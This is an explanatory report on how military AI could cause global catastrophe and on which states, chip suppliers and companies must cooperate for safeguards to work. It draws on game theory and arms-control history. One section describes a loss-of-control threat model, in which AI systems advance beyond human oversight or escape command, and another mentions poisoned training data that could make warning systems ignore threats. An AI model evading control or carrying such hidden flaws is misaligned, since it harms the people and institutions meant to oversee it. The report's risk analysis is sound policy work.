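# Who must cooperate to reduce catastrophic risks from military AI

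## How could military AI cause a catastrophe, and what measures are proposed?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, intelligence, planning, early warning, cyber operations and command. Most of it, such as software that predicts when a lorry will need a new gearbox, could fail without endangering many people. A few uses worry researchers far more because they involve nuclear weapons or could draw the great powers (here the United States, China and Russia) into a war with one another. Governments and outside experts have proposed many measures against such catastrophes, from changes to one army's rules to worldwide treaties. The measures differ in whose cooperation they need, and one that would remove a great danger is of little use if the states it depends on will never join.

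In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They concede that any such number is contestable. They find that fewer military uses of AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe of this size than the public debate about "killer robots" would suggest.

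### What armed forces use AI for

Militaries have used automation since at least the Second World War, when navies fired torpedoes that homed in on sound. During the 1991 Gulf War, American planners used an AI program to schedule transport. Maas and colleagues list the main uses today as logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber defence and offence, early warning, missile defence, and self-driving vehicles on land, at sea and in the air.

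Decision support systems, which make recommendations but leave decisions to people, made headlines during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, or over 400 a day. AI was only part of the reason for that pace, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told reporters that the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.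 By late November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

Autonomy in the weapon itself has gone furthest in Ukraine. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that steer themselves, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike a target with no operator. Many drones are much less autonomous. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones for which an operator marks an area on a map. The software plans routes for the whole group, the drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator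 takes manual control for the last few minutes.

Planning staffs use AI too. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a survey for Harvard's Belfer Center, cites the example of researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China, who have generated military simulations with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### AI in nuclear decisions

Nuclear command systems are the sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues count the people in them as well, from the radar operator to the head of government, and add the task of preventing an unauthorised launch. Nobody has to hand a machine the launch decision for AI to do harm here. A plausible sequence runs like this:

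1. Software that processes radar, satellite or intelligence data misreads a harmless event, or an enemy feeds it false data.
2. The result reaches officers as a confident assessment whose basis they cannot inspect. People under time pressure tend to defer to such outputs, a habit known as automation bias.
3. Leaders believe they have only minutes, partly because they expect the rival's machines to be fast as well, and they skip checks they would otherwise make.
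4. They raise the alert level, or launch. The rival's own systems register the change, and the rival responds.

Something close to this sequence happened in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded it as an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the case to argue that false alarms predate AI, but AI makes them harder to catch. Officers have more trouble seeing why an alarm is false when nobody can trace the model's reasoning, and faster systems leave them less time to question it.

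Military AI could also cause a catastrophe less directly. Maas and colleagues describe disinformation during a crisis, AI-aided cyberattacks on nuclear command, and faults in supporting systems such as power grids. A third party could use disinformation or cyberattacks to provoke a conflict between two nuclear powers. If naval drones could track missile submarines, one side might believe that a first strike would succeed, and the other might act early out of fear. Some of these risks exist even if the technology doesn't work, as long as a rival believes it does.

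The case that military AI could cause a catastrophe is very strong on the size of the harm, but the evidence on its likelihood is thin. An American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. By one estimate, an exchange of about 100 nuclear bombs would put two billion people at risk of starvation, although scientists still dispute the climate models behind such figures. On likelihood, the Federation of American Scientists finds few, if any, AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises that anyone could use to check a system's performance. The Iran war offers evidence of hurried review. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time operators have to examine a proposed target "exceedingly small". But that evidence is about conventional bombing, and the people who handle nuclear warnings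 work under different safeguards.

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch with Perimeter, a system that could launch its arsenal semi-automatically if it detected nuclear strikes and lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in building something similar. That could change, because automation might make nuclear threats more effective, a possibility that *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines. AI is also entering the systems that support launch decisions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that the United States is modernising its nuclear command and that its early-warning systems are already partly automated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes this integration as under way without safety frameworks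 in place.

AI could also make nuclear command safer, since better processing could catch a false alarm that a tired crew would miss. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024, and again in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Still, Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, ranks nuclear command as the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems are enough to create the danger, by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Of the four routes to catastrophe, this one has the strongest support, mainly because nuclear weapons already exist.

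### Incidents between autonomous systems

Suppose two rival navies keep armed drones on patrol in the same strait. One drone makes a manoeuvre that was not covered in the training of the other side's software, and the other drone fires. Commanders on both sides must then decide whether this was a malfunction or an attack, and they may not be able to find out quickly, because the drone's record does not explain why it fired. If they assume an attack and retaliate, backing down becomes politically difficult, and each retaliation leads the enemy to expect another. Garcia warns that accidental escalation could result from systems that fail, are hacked, or cannot determine how to respond to one another.

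From there the fighting can spread to targets far more important than a drone. Some radars and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a strike on one of them, meant only to blind the enemy's ships, can look like the start of an attack on the nuclear arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists treats this entanglement of cyber, conventional and nuclear operations as a main way in which a local failure becomes a strategic one. This route leads first to great-power war, which may then become nuclear.

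The case for this route rests on reasoning and analogy. Warship crews have made fatal mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had no AI aboard, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Yet the disaster did not lead to full war between the two countries, and a sceptic could add that restraint should be easier after the loss of a drone, because there is no dead crew to avenge. But governments that lose only machines may send them into riskier places and have more incidents. No two great powers have yet fought each other with such weapons, so the record cannot settle the question, and the route seems plausible but untested.

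### Cheap weapons in great numbers

A third worry is small drones that hunt people. A state or terrorist group that could buy them by the hundred thousand could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb without needing uranium or plutonium. Maas and colleagues examine the physicist Anthony Aguirre's cost estimate. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and half of them fail, so each death costs $200. Delivery doubles that to $400, so an attack that caused 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million.

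Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms would cause a global catastrophe. They argue that states with nuclear weapons already have a somewhat cheaper way to destroy a city, since an American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million. A 2019 forecast put military purchases of attack drones worldwide at only about 2,000 over the following decade. Terrorists would struggle to prepare such a large attack undetected, and the very small drones that a factory could make by the million lack the range and payload to kill reliably. Maas and colleagues accept that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki, but they consider a million deaths across several regions unlikely in the near future. They leave open some harder cases, such as swarms that carry biological or chemical agents, or a government that uses swarms against its own population.

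Some of those figures are out of date. *What happens when war gets automated?*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000. At that price, killing a million people would cost a billion dollars, which many governments could afford. The procurement forecast also predates the drone war in Ukraine, and Maas and colleagues observed that civilian factories, which sold about five million consumer drones in 2020, could make attacks on a catastrophic scale feasible if they all switched to weapons. Their objection about supply is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. An attacker would still have to deliver the drones and overcome defences, and it is unclear why a state with nuclear weapons would bother. Swarms are still the least convincing of the four routes as a direct cause of global catastrophe, though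 they could much more plausibly cause massacres.

### A race for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which developers train on very large numbers of advanced chips. If the leaders of one great power think a rival is about to gain a permanent lead in systems that would decide military and scientific competition, they have reason to hurry. They may field models before anyone has tested them properly and relax safety rules that slow their own laboratories.

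One possible outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's command and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes a fast version from a gradual one. In the fast version, AI takes over AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and the systems advance faster than people can oversee them. In the gradual version, armies, companies and governments hand over one function after another until people no longer have much say. War between states is another possible outcome, even without any loss of control. A state that fears falling behind could attack its rival's laboratories or data centres, by sabotage or by missile, to prevent the rival from gaining a lead, and the rival might treat this as an act of war.

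Experts disagree more about loss of control than about anything else in this field. Some regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and expect it to spread slowly and cause manageable accidents, while others expect autonomous systems far more powerful than people. In May 2026 the Federation judged that existing systems did not yet appear to have the full range of capabilities needed for loss of control, but it took the possibility seriously. Maas and colleagues left it out of their chapter. The risk that sabotage leads to catastrophe depends less on who is right, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress. Sabotage is also easier to imagine than it once was, and the Federation cites the wars in Ukraine and Iran as evidence that data centres and cables are becoming military targets.

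### The measures and the actors

The proposals fall into seven families.

- Domestic rules bind one state's own forces, as would the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to make of its own nuclear systems.
- Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lower the chance of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons.
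- Commitments on nuclear command are promises to keep the decision to launch in human hands, such as the one the American and Chinese presidents made in 2024.
- Chip restrictions use export controls, which require a government licence for certain sales abroad, to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from a rival.
- Verified limits on frontier AI would cap what developers may train or deploy, and give other parties a means of checking that they comply.
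- Company policies set the terms on which developers let armed forces use their models, such as Anthropic's refusal to let its AI kill without a human in the loop.
- Treaties on autonomous weapons would ban some of these weapons and regulate others, an aim that states have pursued at the United Nations for years without a binding result.

Five groups of actors could take these steps or undermine them. The first is the great powers, the United States, China and Russia, which have large arsenals and their own military AI programmes. The second is the other six of the nine nuclear-armed countries that Schwartz and Horowitz count: Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The third is the chip-supplying states, whose firms design or make advanced AI chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. These are chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South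 Korea and Germany. The fourth is the companies that build the models. Mishra and colleagues point out that governments increasingly rely on these companies for infrastructure and expertise. The fifth is all other states, few of which could build a frontier model but many of which could buy or assemble armed drones. The groups overlap, since the United States is both a great power and a chip-supplying state, and many of the leading AI companies are based there.

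A hotline between Washington and Beijing works once both governments agree to answer it, whatever anyone else does, but a ban on a weapon that costs a few hundred dollars and that a workshop can build from commercial parts may need the cooperation of almost every government.

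## How can one tell who has to cooperate for a measure to work?

A lower risk of accidental nuclear war would benefit Brazil as well as the United States, even if Brazil had done nothing to reduce it. Economists call this a public good, because no country can keep the others from enjoying it and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the work to others. Within a country, the government can levy taxes to pay for the work, but no government has that power over other states. As the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), any arrangement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to join and to keep their word.

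How many of them must join depends on how their separate efforts combine.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other rules matter in practice, especially those in which the largest or the smallest contribution determines the result. Barrett (2007) applied a similar scheme to problems between states in *Why cooperate?* and gave a chapter to mutual restraint, or what states should agree not to do. In the formulas below, x₁ is the first actor's effort, xₙ is the last actor's, and X is the safety that all of them get.

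Sometimes one actor's effort is enough. Under what Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule, the result equals the largest single contribution, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines with money from a private American charity, and the whole world used them. A military AI example would be a reliable test for whether an enemy has fed false data to early-warning software. If one laboratory devised and published such a test, every nuclear-armed state could use it. But an army might well prefer to keep the test secret, and then it would protect only its owner. As a rule of thumb, Barrett's chapter suggests that a single country may pay for such an effort alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost.

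Efforts can also add up, so that X = x₁ + … + xₙ. Greenhouse gas cuts work this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The danger that one of the nine nuclear-armed states will start a war by accident works roughly the same way, since each state that makes its own systems safer reduces the total risk.

In other cases, the outcome depends on the least careful actor. This is the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Polio, for example, survives as long as one country fails to eliminate it. Suppose five armies hold the same software for steering swarms of attack drones, and a terrorist group needs only one copy. Guarding four of the servers well does little good if the fifth is easy to break into.

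Finally, a measure may work only if every actor holds back. Let x be 1 for an actor that holds back and 0 for one that does not. Then X = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, which is zero if even one actor does not hold back. If the United States and China agreed to stop training AI models above a certain size and one of them carried on, the other would have a strong reason to resume, and the benefit would be lost. For yes-or-no choices, this formula gives the same results as the weakest-link formula, but the actors' motives differ. No country gains an advantage by keeping polio, whereas a state that secretly stops holding back may pull ahead of its rivals.

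The rule also affects how hard people try. Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule reduces the usual shortage of public goods, because anyone who shirks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. The best-shot rule makes the shortage worse, because each actor can hope that another will contribute instead. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with people who chose their contributions in sequence, and strongly confirmed them.

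That is encouraging for weakest-link problems, but only among actors who want the good. Under the same rule, anyone who doesn't want it or can't afford it can block it. Barrett's chapter puts the return on the campaign to eradicate smallpox at $459 for every dollar, perhaps the best investment in any global good, but the campaign nearly failed. It had barely enough money and needed some political luck.

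Few real problems fit one formula exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (short title), a 2007 paper on such games, treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range. In the stolen software example, the thieves may not know which server is easiest to enter, so better security on the second-weakest server would still help a little.

### The smallest sufficient coalition

The smallest sufficient coalition is the smallest set of actors whose compliance gives a measure most of its effect, even if everyone else stays out. One can find it by imagining that every actor complies, then removing actors one at a time, starting with those whose absence weakens the measure least, and stopping before the measure loses most of its effect.

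Some states can reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war without the others' cooperation, even though one accident in the most careless state would be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of nine states has a 0.1% chance per year of causing such an accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.90%. If two states halve their own risk and the other seven do nothing, the total falls to about 0.80%. If this were a true weakest-link problem, in which the total risk depended only on the most careless state, the efforts of those two would have achieved nothing.

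The right-hand column of the table changes one assumption and gives one careless state a risk of 1%.

| Who halves their own risk | Nine equally careful states | One careless state, eight careful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.90% | 1.79% |
| Two careful states | 0.80% | 1.69% |
| The careless state alone | (does not apply) | 1.29% |
| All nine | 0.45% | 0.90% |

If "most of the effect" means more than half of what all nine states could achieve, the smallest sufficient coalition has five members when the states are alike. When one state is much more dangerous than the rest, that state alone is enough. The number of governments that have accepted a measure is therefore a poor guide to its effect, since eight of nine may have accepted it without the most dangerous one. The sum is also a simplification, because one state's false alarm can set off another's, so the risks are not independent.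 A state that improves its own warning systems may lower its neighbours' risk too, which the table does not include.

### Six questions about a measure

A coordination requirement specifies who must cooperate, how far they must bind themselves, and for how long. Six questions are usually enough to work it out.

1. Which actors are irreplaceable? Only a few countries make the machines that produce advanced chips, so a restriction on chips could hardly work without them. An army that buys cheap drone parts, by contrast, can usually find another seller.

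2. What does one holdout do to the effect? Sometimes very little. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book under the same title, gives the example of Monaco, which emits too little to matter for the climate. Sometimes a holdout ruins everything, as with polio. It may also gain from the others' restraint. Barrett's chapter describes how countries that cut their pollution raise their own industry's costs, so that production moves to countries that have not. If three exporters stopped selling autonomous weapons, a fourth might get their customers.

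3. How deep does the commitment go? The parties might only have to talk, or they might have to disclose what they own, or accept limits on it. Confidence-building measures stay near the shallow end. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and they present confidence-building measures as another useful tool.

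4. Can the parties verify it? Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. They did it by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI. A state could also install new software as soon as the inspectors had left, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out. They suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones, however clever or stupid their software.

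5. How long must it last? A promise to keep drones out of a strait during one crisis needs only a few weeks of good behaviour. A limit on frontier AI might have to outlive several governments, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that leaders cannot bind their successors.

6. Do the parties want it? Governments may agree that an outcome is good for all of them and still fail to reach it, for reasons that the next part takes up.

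How a measure is verified can change who has to join. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This would need far fewer governments than a universal treaty, but it would also need companies, so the smaller coalition would not necessarily be easier to form.

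### Two games that look alike

Jervis uses two games to show why states that would all gain from restraint may not achieve it. In the stag hunt, which comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays at their post, but if any of them runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes. The prisoner's dilemma adds a temptation to exploit the others.

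Suppose navies A and B must each decide whether to deploy armed autonomous drones in a disputed strait. The numbers below show how each navy ranks the outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A deploys** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
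| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A deploys** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The tables differ only in each navy's preferred outcome, which is shared restraint in the stag hunt and deploying while the other holds back in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the stag hunt, A does best to match what it expects B to do. A's first choice is for both to hold back, followed by deploying alone, both deploying, and holding back alone. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 8, 4 and 0 points to A, and let p be the probability that B holds back. A can expect 10p points from holding back and 8p + 4(1 − p) from deploying, so it should hold back if p is above two-thirds. If holding back alone would instead expose A to a crushing attack, worth −20 points, A would need to be more than 92% sure that B will hold back. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the problem, and he concludes that a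 state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. In a stag hunt, a measure can therefore work by giving each side better information about the other or by making betrayal less deadly, and a hotline or advance notice of exercises may be enough.

Information alone doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. A does better to deploy whether or not B does, and the same is true for B, so both deploy and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews results showing that cooperation can last if the game is repeated and the players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. Verification therefore matters much more than in a stag hunt. Punishment also requires a later round, and a government that expects the first country to reach some level of AI to stay ahead for good may not believe there will be one.

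Dasdan compares AI qualitatively with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and judges the conditions for AI to be worse on most of them. Dasdan also claims that AI development is a dilemma of this kind only if certain inequalities between the payoffs hold. Those payoffs depend on what leaders want, which outsiders can seldom observe. Leaders may even misdescribe their own position. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and recommended building. The memorandum omitted the possibility that neither would build, and an official who overlooks that option will find a reason to compete in either game.

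### Why each extra party matters

Suppose that a measure works only if every needed party joins, and that each joins independently with a probability of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that all join is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two parties, 0.33 for five and 0.13 for nine. A measure that needs nine governments will therefore probably fail, even if each of them is probably willing.

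Governments, however, rarely decide independently whether to join a treaty, as Barrett's chapter observes. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, Australia also stayed out, and Canada ratified only after some hesitation. Suppose each of the nine states still has an overall 0.8 chance of joining, but eight of them follow the ninth, joining with probability 0.95 if it joins and 0.2 if it does not. The chance that all nine join then rises from 0.13 to 0.53. For a measure with many parties, it may therefore help to focus most of the diplomatic effort on one or two governments that others follow.

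A government may also become less willing to join as more of its neighbours do, since restraint by others can make a weapon scarcer and more valuable. Assuming that every party is equally willing is also optimistic, because the states with the most to give up, whose membership matters most, are likely to be the most reluctant.

Treaties can lower the risk of joining through a minimum-participation clause, under which no state is bound until a set number of states, or certain named ones, have ratified. Barrett's chapter gives the example of a pollution agreement between the United States and Canada over the Great Lakes that takes effect only if both ratify, and that each will keep only while the other does. In a stag hunt, such a clause almost removes the worst outcome, because no government has to hold back before the others commit. It helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state can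 still ratify and then cheat. The threat to stop complying in response is believable between two parties but often not among many, because the members still complying would mostly hurt themselves by abandoning the agreement. For example, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol without the United States.

The threshold for a treaty to take effect is hard to choose. If it is too low, the treaty takes effect without the countries that matter, as Kyoto did. If it requires everyone, each state has a veto. Scharre and Lamberth quote a Belgian delegate who recalled in 1907 that most powers had seemed ready to give up submarines in 1899, provided that all of them agreed. Submarines were not banned because the powers did not all agree.

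Other treaty terms can persuade holdouts to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it once enough states had signed, and later amendments paid poorer members for the extra cost of complying. Anomaly grants that this design solved the free-rider problem but doubts that it fully explains why Montreal did better than the Kyoto Protocol, since there were cheap substitutes for the chemicals Montreal banned but not for fossil fuels. Good drafting likewise can't do much for a military AI measure that asks armies to give up something they consider irreplaceable.

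### What past arms control supports

Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts to control weapons, from ancient India to the cluster-bomb treaty of 2008. They concluded that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the horror or instability that a weapon causes, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can see that others obey, and how many states have to agree. They write that feasibility increases "when fewer countries are necessary".

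Military value counts most in their account, and the cases support this. Popes banned the crossbow, at least against Christians, in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle for a moment. The evidence that clarity matters is also good. In the Second World War the major powers largely kept to "no gas" on the battlefield, but limits on bombing gave way after German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. The old rules of naval war required submarine crews to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and then save its sailors. Crews could hardly obey these rules, because a submarine on the surface was easy to ram and had no room for passengers.

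Fear of retaliation mattered more than legal form. Germany used poison gas extensively during the Second World War, but never against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. The United States and the Soviet Union signed no agreement on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, yet both refrained from deploying them on a large scale.

The claim about the number of states has weaker support. Its best evidence is the Cold War, when two hostile superpowers agreed to complicated limits on weapons that both valued highly. But some agreements between only a few states have broken down, and some with many members have survived.

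| Agreement | Parties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five naval powers | Limits lasted 14 years, until Japan refused to renew them |
| Pause in nuclear tests | United States and Soviet Union | Lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in 1961 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | Washington announced its withdrawal in 2001 |
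| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | United States and Soviet Union | Ended in 2019 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Nearly all states | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, where many had expected 25 to 30 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 164 states by 2022 | Members removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined |

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the end of the test pause to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume and a contest for world opinion, none of which required a third country. Scharre and Lamberth trace the end of the two missile treaties to third countries. The United States left the first because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the second, signed in 1987, did not bind China. On this reading, the treaties failed when two parties were no longer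 enough, which fits the claim about numbers quite well. But Russia had also cheated on the 1987 treaty by testing missiles it banned, which was a problem between the two parties alone. Fujimoto and Benz record that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

The large agreements are no easier to interpret. Many of them covered things that few armies wanted, such as weapons on the moon, and Washington and Moscow did most of the negotiating. Mines are useful to armies, and the great powers stayed out of the mine ban. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia. Scharre and Lamberth also chose their cases and graded the outcomes themselves, and they ran no statistical test to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effects of a weapon's usefulness or the clarity of the rule.

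The cases do suggest that when a weapon is valuable and the rules are complicated, two governments can reach agreements that a hundred probably could not. Having few parties does much less to make an agreement last, especially if other states acquire the same weapon. Scharre and Lamberth expect military AI to spread widely, so a coalition that is large enough when a measure begins may be too small a few years later.

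## What can nuclear-armed states do alone, and where must all of them act?

A nuclear-armed state can make its nuclear command systems safer on its own. It decides whether to leave the launch decision to a person, how to test its warning software, how often to search its command network for faults, and who must approve a new autonomous weapon. Safer choices mostly benefit the state that makes them, but they also benefit its neighbours. They are harder for a state that expects a sudden attack, so the behaviour of other nuclear-armed states also matters.

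### Steps that need no foreign consent

The most basic rule is that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The US Congress wrote a version of it into the defence authorisation act that President Biden signed in December 2024, which makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement of "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already promised, in a joint paper in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. All three repeated the promise at the United Nations in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025).

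The American act deals with how the weapons work, whether an order is genuine and how officers carry it out. The word "informing" extends the joint promise to the radar and intelligence that a president or prime minister relies on when deciding, which is where an AI error would probably start.

Better testing is the usual remedy proposed for faulty warnings. For systems close to nuclear command, the Federation of American Scientists recommends approval requirements that get stricter as the risk rises, independent reviewers, logs that auditors can inspect, and tests of how operators behave when using the software. It also wants governments to be able to judge a model's abilities without relying on the vendor's claims.

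Engineers have few real nuclear crises to test software against, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) warns that software which does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system gets through n realistic trials without a false alarm, engineers can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. A simulator can produce that many, but nobody knows how closely they resemble a real crisis. Engineers can therefore find faults by testing much more easily than they can show that a system is reliable.

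A nuclear-armed state can review its whole command network for other kinds of fault without any rival taking part. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent computer chip caused American warning displays to show a Soviet missile attack. The fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes would search for modern equivalents. Reviewers would now also have to look for poisoned training data. Mennesson and Harjani warn that such data could make a system ignore a particular threat, and that the flaw could stay hidden until a crisis. No government would want a rival to take part, because the review produces a list of that government's weak points.

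Rules on autonomous weapons are the most public of the four steps, at least in the United States. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against a salvo of missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. When the directive came out, an official stressed that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense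 reported.

Washington can tighten or loosen that policy alone, and is now revising it. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also speeds up the military's adoption of AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. In July the update was still pending. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials have set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

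The directive also has a gap, because it governs weapons but largely excludes the software that finds and ranks targets for them. CSIS would rewrite the definitions so that the whole chain from detection to strike counts as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest approach, mainly because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Even the CSIS definition may be too narrow for nuclear risk. Early-warning software does not select targets or fire weapons, so a government that wants to control it needs a separate rule.

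### Why act if rivals do not?

Human checks cost time. Suppose that a second team must confirm every warning before it reaches the president, and that this takes three minutes. Let f be the yearly chance of a false alarm that would otherwise lead to a launch, and c the share of such alarms that the team would catch. Let a be the yearly chance of a real surprise attack, and v the chance that losing three minutes would cost the state its ability to retaliate. If the two disasters are equally bad, the check is worth having when

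f × c > a × v.

With invented figures of 0.1% for f, 90% for c, 0.01% for a and 10% for v, the left side is 0.09% and the right side is 0.001%. The check would prevent a mistaken war 90 times as often as it deprived the state of its chance to retaliate. A government has even more reason to adopt the check if it thinks starting a nuclear war by mistake is worse than losing the ability to answer one. The benefit also doesn't depend on the rival's good behaviour, because the rival will probably retaliate against a mistaken launch however well or badly it has designed its own software.

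Britain and France are the least vulnerable. Each relies on missile submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so losing a few minutes matters very little to them. They resemble the states Jervis describes that can survive being cheated.

Other states can't, such as one that keeps its missiles at known sites a few minutes' flight from its rival and whose leaders seriously fear a first strike. If a is 1% and v is 90%, the right side of the inequality rises to 0.9%, ten times the left side, and the same check looks reckless. Faster AI could help the rival find mobile launchers or plan a strike more quickly. Even if it does neither, it raises the leaders' estimates of a and v, which makes the check look riskier. This can happen even if the rival hasn't automated its own launch decision.

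Without anyone's consent, a state under such pressure can still hide, harden or disperse its forces so that v falls. But this costs far more than a new procedure, and the rival may see it as an arms build-up.

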